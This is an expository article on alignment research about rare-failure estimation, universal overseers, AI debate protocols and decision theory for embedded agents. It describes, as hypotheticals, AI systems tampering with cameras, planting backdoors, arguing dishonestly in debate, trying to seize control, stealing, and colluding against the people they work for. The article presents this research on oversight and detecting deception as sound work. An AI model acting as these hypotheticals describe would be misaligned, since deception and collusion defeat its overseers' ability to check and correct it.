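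One proposed method approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, five stages give a probability of one in 100,000. The method starts from a simplified distribution of the model's internal numbers and generates new cases beyond the current threshold at each stage. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could perform best because its estimates were too high. That bias would suit a cautious safety audit, but quadratic logit decomposition isn't guaranteed to overestimate for another model.

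*predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes another approach, which does not use the model's internal structure. It measures the failure rate in interpolated versions of the model that fail often, then extrapolates to the model itself. This works for any behaviour that a test can mark as pass or fail, including in long conversations. However, it relies on a regular trend that might not hold elsewhere, and ARC's rule forbids that kind of assumption.

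### From random networks to trained ones

Random weights contain so little structure that cumulant propagation works without advice. Training adds structure, which can make previously negligible cumulants important. In 2025 ARC reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights. The advice for these networks consists of tables of coefficients that a program could collect during training, but ARC had not yet found an efficient way to combine them in every case. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano conceded in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks, one with 432 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list.

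Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights again at every step, are an open problem even when the weights are random. The repetition lets interesting structure arise by chance much more often than in an ordinary network, and a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation. ARC thinks solving the random case might be major progress towards proving the whole principle.

ARC also has no settled format for advice, but its best guess is some form of compression. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed determines all its weights, but running that program means repeating the entire training. ARC suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster. It says that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure here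 would be a serious warning sign.

ARC has so far given little attention to real input data, whose distribution it plans to learn from samples.

An estimator also doesn't determine what counts as a catastrophe. ARC would need a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, and it has spent very little time on this recently. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that such a function can't be found in the weights, because following an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent depending on what the person meant and on circumstances outside the model.

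A detector can also approve an output for the wrong reason. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that the detector monitors only through cameras. The picture is the same whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. ARC hopes to explain why the picture normally looks right during training, and then flag any case where it looks right for a different reason. Training would penalise flagged outputs as if they were catastrophes. But ARC concedes that nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and it has mostly set the problem aside. Christiano suggests that a good estimator could at least answer the simpler question of how likely an investigation of the incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to seize control, unless the model could fool the investigators too.

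### The odds and the objections

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically, extend them to models trained on real data, and use them to answer questions that sampling can't. The biggest doubt is still whether explanations are practical to find. If the plan is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

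Christiano regards the plan as insurance. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan about a zero percent chance of success, and recalled that people at ARC usually said 10 to 20 percent.

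One of Matolcsi's main worries was that a program looking for explanations would have no clear stopping point. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The program might use up its available computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to limit its explanations this way, and now wants a single explanation of all the structure that training has produced. The estimator would handle the endless unstructured details by computing for longer. He accepts that this makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier step of explaining trained networks.

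Matolcsi also pointed out that a model's success can depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, the internet or the people it talks to. Christiano would treat how these things behave as further facts to learn from data, for instance that a calculator gives correct results. If the model builds another AI, ARC offers no guarantee that the new one will be aligned. A more practical problem is that developers may keep building on an old model whose early training ARC never observed. Matolcsi thought ARC might then have to ask them to train a new model from scratch.

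He was also not convinced that every mathematical pattern has a simple explanation. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

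In his reply to Matolcsi, Hilton said that one of the objections that worried him most was that small probabilities might get lost in the noise. An estimator with a typical error of one in a million can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a billion. In the test on random networks, ARC's method lost its advantage at about one in 57 million, and the catastrophe in ARC's example with three conditions is more than ten billion times rarer than that. Hilton's case for the research does not depend on the full plan, because he thinks a formal theory of explanations that works convincingly on neural networks would very probably be useful for something.

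Dmitry Vaintrob made a broader criticism before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle. He thought heuristic arguments were worth studying, but saw little evidence that they should be the foundation for understanding neural networks in general. He compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata. He also wanted more tests on real networks. For example, he asked which presumption of independence would account for the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in a network that generates images.

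Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's research in years, and agreed that ARC had focused too much on one narrow version of its idea. But he defended the search for a mathematical definition of explanation, partly because attempts to explain networks in human terms had rarely beaten simple baselines at useful tasks. Vaintrob thought that beating baselines was too demanding a test for a young science, since by the same standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until breeders used his theory to improve crops. ARC has since adopted a demanding test of its own that anyone can check, which is whether a mechanistic estimate is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute.

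## How can a judge assess a computation it cannot repeat?

Suppose an AI system submits a software change too long for anyone to read and reports that the new code is correct. What the code does with a given input is a logical fact, but the people who must accept or reject the change cannot trace every step or repeat the reasoning behind it. Their confidence in the code is a bounded reasoner's credence, like a gambler's credence about a distant digit of pi. They are worse off than the gambler in one way, because much of their evidence comes from a system that may be mistaken or trying to mislead them.

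### Deferring to a better-informed forecaster

One remedy is an overseer, such as a large team of people with AI assistants, that is better informed than the system it checks. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define "better informed". No overseer can be more accurate than the system on every question, so the definition cannot require that. True information sometimes makes an estimate less accurate. For instance, checking the number plate 7614829 for small factors raised the estimated chance that it was prime, although it is composite.

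Christiano therefore compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a third. Let E₁[X] and E₂[X] be two forecasters' estimates of a quantity X, and let E stand for the expectations of a judge. From the judge's standpoint, E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the forecasters' estimates,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The left side is what the judge expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what the judge then expects E₁'s estimate to be. If the judge learns that E₁ estimates X at 0.7 and E₂ estimates it at 0.4, the judge's own estimate must be 0.7. "Suitable" roughly means that Φ is simple and can be established from approximate values of finitely many estimates. This restriction avoids paradoxes about beliefs that refer to themselves, much as continuous orders do in logical induction.

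For example, suppose Ana and Ben see a random seven-digit number that the judge cannot see. Let X be 1 if the number is prime and 0 otherwise. Ana checks for the factors 2, 3 and 5, while Ben checks only for 2.

| Number | Share of all seven-digit numbers | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Share that are prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 15/30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, divisible by 3 or 5 | 7/30 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
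| Not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 8/30 | 0.244 | 0.130 | 0.244 |

A judge who hears both estimates should always adopt Ana's. A judge who hears only Ben's estimate of 0.130 learns that the number is odd and has a 0.130 chance of being prime. The judge then expects Ana's estimate to average 8/15 × 0.244 = 0.130, so the equation still holds. The equation fails if Ana and Ben swap places, because a judge who hears 0 from Ana and 0.130 from Ben should expect 0. Ana therefore dominates Ben on this question. If Ben had tested for the factor 7 instead, neither would dominate the other, since each would sometimes rule out a number that the other had not. A dominant forecaster has to take account of everything useful that the other has worked out.

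### What universality was meant to secure

Nobody can simply ask a computation for its opinions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to one. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves imply beliefs about which lines of play are good. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, we might credit it with knowing that the number is prime. (Christiano is unsure whether this last method can be made precise, because it involves imagining different mathematics.)

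An overseer is universal if, for every computation C, a version of the overseer with slightly more resources than C dominates every set of beliefs we could reasonably attribute to C. One form of the goal is for a team with a budget of *kn* to dominate any such team with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* above 1. The overseer may also use clues from C's training, as ARC's estimators would later use advice.

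Universality is meant to protect against deception. Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take control. If the backdoor would really work, a universal overseer knows about it too. C could still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that seemed silly to the overseer but turned out to be true, so the judge can rule out only an *expected* advantage for C. Christiano thinks this is enough, because people worry about AI because of arguments for expecting harm, and universality would answer those arguments. The condition is also demanding, since it requires that no finite amount of information about the two sets of beliefs would give the judge a reason to side with C.

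In comments on the article, readers pointed out problems with the condition for a dominant forecaster. If the judge has just thought of a random number, a dominant forecaster has to know that number too. One reader suggested a weaker condition, that once the judge has heard the dominant forecaster's estimate, further facts about the forecasters should not matter. But suppose the judge knows which of two programs will run, while Ana and Ben know only what each program would print. Ana's estimate of the output is then an average over both programs, and the judge would do better to ask what the program that will run would print. So the weaker condition still requires Ana to know what the judge knows.

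Universality therefore depends on who is judging. Engineers might consider their overseer universal while its users, who know different things, do not. A judge who knows little is also easier to satisfy. For example, someone who knows little chemistry might expect an AI system to do well even though any chemist could foresee a disaster. Christiano attributed this to a flaw in the definition and hoped for a better one that would not depend on the judge's standpoint.

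Another reader objected that a program's outputs never determine its beliefs, so the beliefs come from whoever interprets the program. Christiano's definition allows for this by requiring the overseer to dominate the beliefs that any reasonable interpretation assigns to the program. Far-fetched interpretations add little difficulty, because beliefs are hard to match only when substantial computation went into making them accurate.

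Christiano worries most about a computation that works well for reasons nobody can state. Suppose a search through many programs finds one that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to an obscure rule. Its record of predictions is a reason to trust it, so the overseer cannot ignore what the rest of the table implies. But the overseer first has to work out what the entries refer to. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the program. ARC's plan now relies on a similar hope about explaining neural networks.

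### False claims with no findable flaw

Christiano's candidates for a universal overseer include debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each round narrows the dispute to one part of the argument, until it is simple enough for the judge to settle. A dispute about a huge change to a company's software might come down to which version of a library the company uses, which a person can look up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard problems this way, but they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

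In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated argument problem. As far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied, and a judge could not distinguish them from honest ones.

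A simple case, adapted from one of their examples, uses the challenge number RSA-2048. A fast test shows both debaters that it is not prime. The dishonest debater still argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. Exactly one of these two statements is false. An honest debater who could always tell which one to attack, round after round, could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do.

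Barnes and Christiano also describe how a debater can use formal logic to defend a false claim F. The debater picks an unrelated statement B that seems 50 percent likely, and asserts both "B implies F" and "if B implies F, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Splitting both again in the same way gives four statements, and still only one is false, because a true claim always splits into two true ones. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and the honest debater gives each a credence of 0.999. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1 percent chance of finding the false one.

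The honest debater is certain that one of the 1,024 statements is false, but the debater's credences for the individual statements don't show this. Someone who assumed the statements were independent would calculate from those credences a 37 percent chance that all of them are true. The judge can't simply take the honest debater's word that one is false, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct proof.

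### Betting on the parts

The obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest side has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift that burden to the side making the argument. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, puts probabilities on them. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states how likely a "yes" is, and the prover receives a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
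2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false parts. This implies a probability for each part and a new probability for the whole claim.
4. If the new probability for the whole differs from the old one in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
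5. The prover picks one part as the next claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the verdict replaces the estimator's new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose a dishonest prover uses the logic recipe to split a false claim into four parts. The estimator is sure that exactly one part is false but can't tell which, so it gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part 0.75. If the prover can't tell either, and picks a part and says that 0.75 is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so the prover can't expect to gain by hiding a flaw it can't find itself.

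### Arguments that survive small errors

The protocol accepts only some honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated.

In one example, a claim about a drug counts as true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require about a quarter of the supporting studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a 1 percent chance of error, but the proof certainly fails.

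A dishonest estimator can exploit an unstable argument. Suppose the rules assume that ρ is 4, and an honest prover splits a true claim once, into 100 necessary steps. An honest estimator would accept the claim and pay the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. But if the estimator calls the claim false and says that exactly one unknown step is wrong, its probabilities are consistent and each step's probability is off by only 0.01. The prover picks a step, a person finds it true, and the estimator loses just 0.01. An honest estimator would give exactly these probabilities to an obfuscated argument with 100 parts. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

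The main theorem has two halves. Let *d* be the number of times that the debate splits a claim. If the prover can answer every part correctly and its splits are ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does. And for any strategy of the prover, there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

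where η is as small as one likes, at the cost of a larger estimator. Honest answers are therefore the most profitable if the prover can find stable arguments and the estimator always adapts to the prover's current strategy. When the prover can't find stable arguments, its reward should fall below a known level, which would warn the developers that training had failed.

The original proof was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version limits the overall probability that each part is wrong.

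### What the estimator has to compute

The estimator does not need to know which parts are true. Its probabilities only have to pass the test that Dwork and colleagues proposed for predictors, with the prover as the tester, so that the prover can't tell simulated answers from true ones. Let *q* be the number of parts in each split and *n* the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator whose size is proportional to

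*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²

is enough, if it can call on the prover's own abilities at every step. The factor 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three parts but more than a billion for ten. This conflicts with the need for stability, since a claim that rests on a majority of 99 studies is stable but would require an impossibly large estimator.

The theorem also does not show how to build the estimator. The proof starts with uniform probabilities and adjusts them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. A small enough estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

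*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the original version for a wider audience. A reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the four-part example, such a prover could pick a true part every time and gain 0.25. Irving answered that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. The two could be copies of one model, or the estimator could see the prover's reasoning. He did not expect the protocol to work against a much stronger prover.

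Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obfuscated argument problem. The protocol prevents deception by rejecting every argument of the suspicious kind, which Barnes had always regarded as possible, but the original problem was to accept the honest ones. Barnes would like a protocol for identifying when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, so their failure to find a mistake in a proof is evidence that it has none, whereas their failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence that it is prime.

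### Tests and a simpler protocol

An early experiment with the protocol made too little progress in training to test the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The estimator's squared error fluctuated but did not consistently improve, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

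Guan and Hou conclude that models may be unable to learn to follow incentives that are good in theory, and that the failure they observed was not just a matter of scale. Their evidence about scale is weak because they used only small models and noisy judgements. They did not test obfuscated arguments, since the models failed to learn even without them.

The three researchers who corrected the proof have since worked with Brown-Cohen on a protocol that needs no probability estimates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the prover splits a claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. The opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the prover then loses. Otherwise the opponent picks one part at random, and the debate continues with that part.

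Suppose the prover claims that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, when at most half do. The prover must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies as supporting it, so a random draw from the claimed supporters has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false answer. If the prover instead claims a majority of 50 studies out of 99, a single false answer could create that majority, and the opponent would object.

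With probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, a false answer to the original question leads, after *d* rounds, to a false answer that a person can catch. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would catch the prover 99 percent of the time. With 99 parts per split, the fully expanded argument would have about 9.5 billion claims to check. The guarantee applies to each question, whereas the earlier theorem covered only an average. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the opponent doesn't have to know which parts are false.

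Even a debate that reliably produces true answers would leave some risks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater could use the transcript to reveal information that it should have kept private. Debate also relies on the people who judge the final claims, and Irving concedes that a systematic bias in their judgements could make debate fail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input among its requirements, along with guarantees that the model explores enough during training.

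### How much computing is enough?

Universality and prover-estimator debate both treat estimates as trustworthy when a bounded reasoner can't predict their errors, the same standard that Kosoy's optimal estimators meet. In universality, that reasoner is the judge, who must have no reason to correct the overseer. In prover-estimator debate, it is the prover, which must have no profitable bet against the estimator. Both conditions are weaker when the reasoner can do less computation, so a judge who thinks for a minute may defer to an overseer whose errors the judge would find with a day's work.

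It is also unsafe to set the budget by what seems infeasible today, as the conjectures refuted in 2026 show. An estimator might be unbeatable as long as factoring is hard, but lose to a prover that discovers a fast way to factor. Using copies of the same model as estimator and prover would help, because any new method would be available to both. A developer would still have to check that the estimator had learned to use it.

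Li and colleagues avoid this dependence, because a random draw is equally likely to catch a false answer however much the prover can compute. The budget that matters is then the number of human judgements the developers can collect. Li and colleagues prove that if every available split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, no protocol that uses people only by asking them questions can work reliably with far fewer than ρ^*d* judgements. When the only honest argument for a true claim needs all of its 100 parts at each of five levels, that comes to about ten billion judgements.

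## How should an agent act when it cannot compute what others will do?

Unlike a judge, who only has to accept or reject an answer, an agent has to act, and the result often depends on computations it can't finish, including the ones other agents are running. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts someone playing a video game with a robot in the real world. The player sits outside the game and, with a good enough memory, could work out what every sequence of button presses would do. The robot is part of the world it is trying to predict, so a complete model of that world would have to include a complete model of the robot, which the robot has no room to store. The paper calls such an agent embedded.

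An embedded agent could know the laws of physics and the exact starting state of the world and still be unsure of almost everything that follows from them, including its own next decision. That decision is a logical fact, like a digit of pi, because the agent's program and inputs determine it. The same is true of the decision of any other program it meets. The agent can't always find out what another program will do by running it, because if two programs each try to predict the other this way, neither ever finishes. At least one of them has to choose while it is still unsure what the other will do.

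### Two similar programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's score, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the players are two similar programs. Whatever one of them chooses, it assigns probability *q* to the other making the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 3*q*, and defecting is worth 1 × *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At *q* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4. If the program assigns each player a probability of 1/2 of cooperating, *q* = 5/7 corresponds to a subjective correlation of 3/7 between the two choices.

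This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which values each action by the payoff the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects. A causal theorist would object that the programs run on separate machines, so neither choice can affect the other. Let *p* be the probability that the other program cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, so defecting is better by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. On this view, a program's cooperation is evidence that its opponent will cooperate, but it doesn't cause the opponent to do so, and it lowers the program's own payoff.

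The reply is most convincing for exact copies with the same inputs. Varying the program's choice while holding its copy's choice fixed would require one computation to give two different outputs. That is mathematically impossible, so the program cannot score 5 and can only choose between 3 and 1. The reply is weaker for programs that are only similar, because their outputs can differ. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and that this control drops sharply as the correlation falls, but they do not know how to make this precise.

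Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its tendency to cooperate as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two AI systems may be similar because they share a base model or because separate training led them to the same solution. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect some connection between its behaviour and its surroundings. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. The theorem does not show that the connection is strong enough to justify cooperating in any particular game.

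### A gain that neither side finds

Even two agents that reason evidentially can fail to cooperate if they assign different values to the correlation. Soto, who argued that such correlations have no settled value, gives an example with two programs, Alice and Bob, that can read each other's code. Alice is considering a commitment that might lead to cooperation.

Suppose Alice and Bob will both defect and score 1 each if Alice does nothing. If she makes the commitment and Bob responds in kind, both score 3. If he takes advantage of it, she scores 0. The commitment is worth making if the chance that Bob responds in kind is above 1/3. Using rules of thumb that have worked well on other mathematical questions, Alice finds a few features of Bob's code that suggest he won't. She puts the chance that he will at 0.2, so her expected score from the commitment is 0.6, and she decides against it. Bob's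 rules, applied to the same code, would have given 0.95, and he would in fact have responded in kind, so both score 1 instead of 3.

Neither ever finds out, because Alice never commits and so never tests her prediction. They could repeat this failure indefinitely, even as their ordinary mathematical beliefs became more accurate.

Talking may not help either. Suppose Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut". Bob learns only that Alice's program prints that sentence in this situation. He still has to predict from its code what the program would do if he said the word, using the same rules of thumb that gave different answers from Alice's.

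### Paying up on a digit already computed

An agent can do worse by reconsidering its plan after learning something. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. A player receives a high or low card at random and may show it. An opponent, who is rewarded for accuracy, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and the player loses *p*² dollars. If the player always shows low cards, the opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, so the player loses nothing on low cards and a dollar on high ones, or 50 cents on average. If the player never shows a card, the opponent states a probability of 1/2 and the player loses 25 cents every time. Never showing is the better plan, but a player who sees a low card will be tempted to show it and lose nothing. An agent that follows updateless decision theory sticks to whatever plan looked best beforehand.

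*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether this advice still holds when the unknown is mathematical. In a problem based on one by Wei Dai, a reliable predictor looks at the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid up had the digit been even. For an agent that has not computed the digit, being the type that pays is worth

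½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars.

However, the agent will have had time to compute the digit before the predictor asks for the money. It would then be paying $100 despite having a proof that the $10,000 was never possible.

The argument for paying starts with an agent that writes a second program to play on its behalf and keeps the winnings. The agent only has to decide whether that program should pay when asked. If the agent's credence about the digit is 0.5, a program that pays has an expected value of $4,950 before the digit is computed, and one that refuses has an expected value of zero, so the agent should write the one that pays. If the agent itself would refuse in the same position, it wants the program to follow a different rule from its own, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself before doing the computation.

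One argument against paying is that the agent would give up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. A coin could have landed the other way, but once the agent has proved that the digit is even, an odd digit is no more possible than 2 + 2 = 5. It seems strange to keep making sacrifices for impossible worlds.

It is also unclear what the predictor should predict. The millionth decimal of pi is a 1, so the predictor must work out what the agent would do after correctly verifying that an odd digit is even. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objects that any answer to this is more or less arbitrary and depends on the details of the predictor's code. An agent that knew the code could alter its own program to produce the answer that pays. The difficulty disappears if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, since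 the agent can be told this even though the digit is odd.

A third objection is that the earlier agent, as *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* describes it, is a limited agent trying to direct a more powerful one. The limited agent also has the harder task. With two possible actions and 20 possible observations, it must choose among 2^20 plans, or about a million, while the later agent only chooses between two actions. The earlier agent also can't plan for possibilities it has not thought of.

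In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one contributor agrees that committing beforehand is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximize expected value under fixed starting beliefs, but sees other reasons against it. The point about expected value seems correct for a clearly defined version of the bet, since an agent with credence 0.5 that the digit is even should commit to paying if it can. People still disagree about which beliefs to treat as the starting ones. An agent that had already found the digit to be even would value the same commitment at −$100. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes choosing the plan with an early stage of a logical inductor, before further computation has ruled out the useful correlations, so the answer depends on how early that stage is.

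### When the action is provably not taken

Evidential reasoning fails for any action that the agent can prove it will not take. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which in this case is 0/0 and therefore undefined. An agent that knows its own program may well be able to prove that it will not take certain actions.

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise the ten. This agent can end up taking the five even though the ten is worth more. To see why, let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

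1. Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. S is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about the ten holds because a false condition implies anything.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's own axioms are strong enough to show this.
4. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 states that whenever such axioms prove "if S has a proof, S is true", they also prove S. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

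Thinking longer does not help, because the reasoning contains no mistake. The agent also never takes the ten, so it never sees what the ten is worth.

If an agent is slightly uncertain about its own action, the conditional probabilities are no longer 0/0, but they can still mislead it. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is malfunctioning and will probably have worse problems later. So the agent expects going right to turn out terribly, and it keeps going left even if the right-hand path is better.

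In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski discusses a similar trap called Troll Bridge. Crossing the bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll may blow the bridge up, which makes crossing worth −10. An agent that conditions on crossing can prove, much as in the five-and-ten problem, that crossing leads to −10, so it refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start. Demski proposes that the agent keep separate expectations about the results of its actions. These would match its conditional expectations in real situations, but a hypothetical proof that crossing is bad would not force the agent to change them. Demski had not yet constructed an agent that works this way.

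### Exploring on purpose

A simpler response is to have the agent sometimes act at random, so that no action ever has probability 0. The agent must not be able to predict when it will do so, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and ignore what it learns from them. One way to ensure this is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its next one.

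This solves the five-and-ten problem, since the agent will eventually take the ten and learn what it is worth. It works less well when others can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not notice or may not think the theft worth punishing. The agent could then learn that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would reject an agent that stole regularly.

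Random exploration also leads copies to defect. Suppose two copies cooperate, except that each independently defects in a random 1% of rounds. When one experiments with defection, it scores 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 on average, against 2.97 when it cooperates, so it will conclude that defecting is better. But if it makes defection its normal policy, its copy will do the same, and both will end up scoring about 1. The experiment misleads because the random choice breaks the correlation that made cooperation worthwhile.

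### Cooperation by proof

Programs that can read each other's code can also use it to decide whether to cooperate. The simplest such program cooperates only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own. It can't be exploited, but it defects against a program that differs only in its formatting. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems likely that they would wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also causes the failure of the agent with the two notes. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S has a proof. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the axioms prove only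 true statements about what programs do.

A real program has to stop searching eventually. Levine explains that two copies of a FairBot that searches only proofs up to length *k* still cooperate once *k* is large enough, but how large is an open problem. If the threshold were known for a standard set of axioms, and were not too large, developers could work out how much computation this type of cooperation requires. Some researchers prefer programs that simulate the opponent and respond to what it does. To avoid an endless loop, such a program acts without simulating anything with a probability of, say, 1 in 20, so the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

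Until it has a proof, the agent can use a logical inductor's probability that the opponent will cooperate, as Levine suggests, but that probability alone does not determine the best action. If the probability is 0.9 and the two choices are unrelated, defecting has an expected payoff of 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. If the opponent's choice tends to match the agent's own, cooperating may be better. The agent therefore needs probabilities for the opponent's choice conditional on each of its own actions, which are the probabilities Alice and Bob disagreed about. Levine also warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might use this ability to collude against the people they work for.

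### Trusting the hypotheses that keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken action would have earned. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. It makes a choice every time and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend a choice and promise a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

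- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

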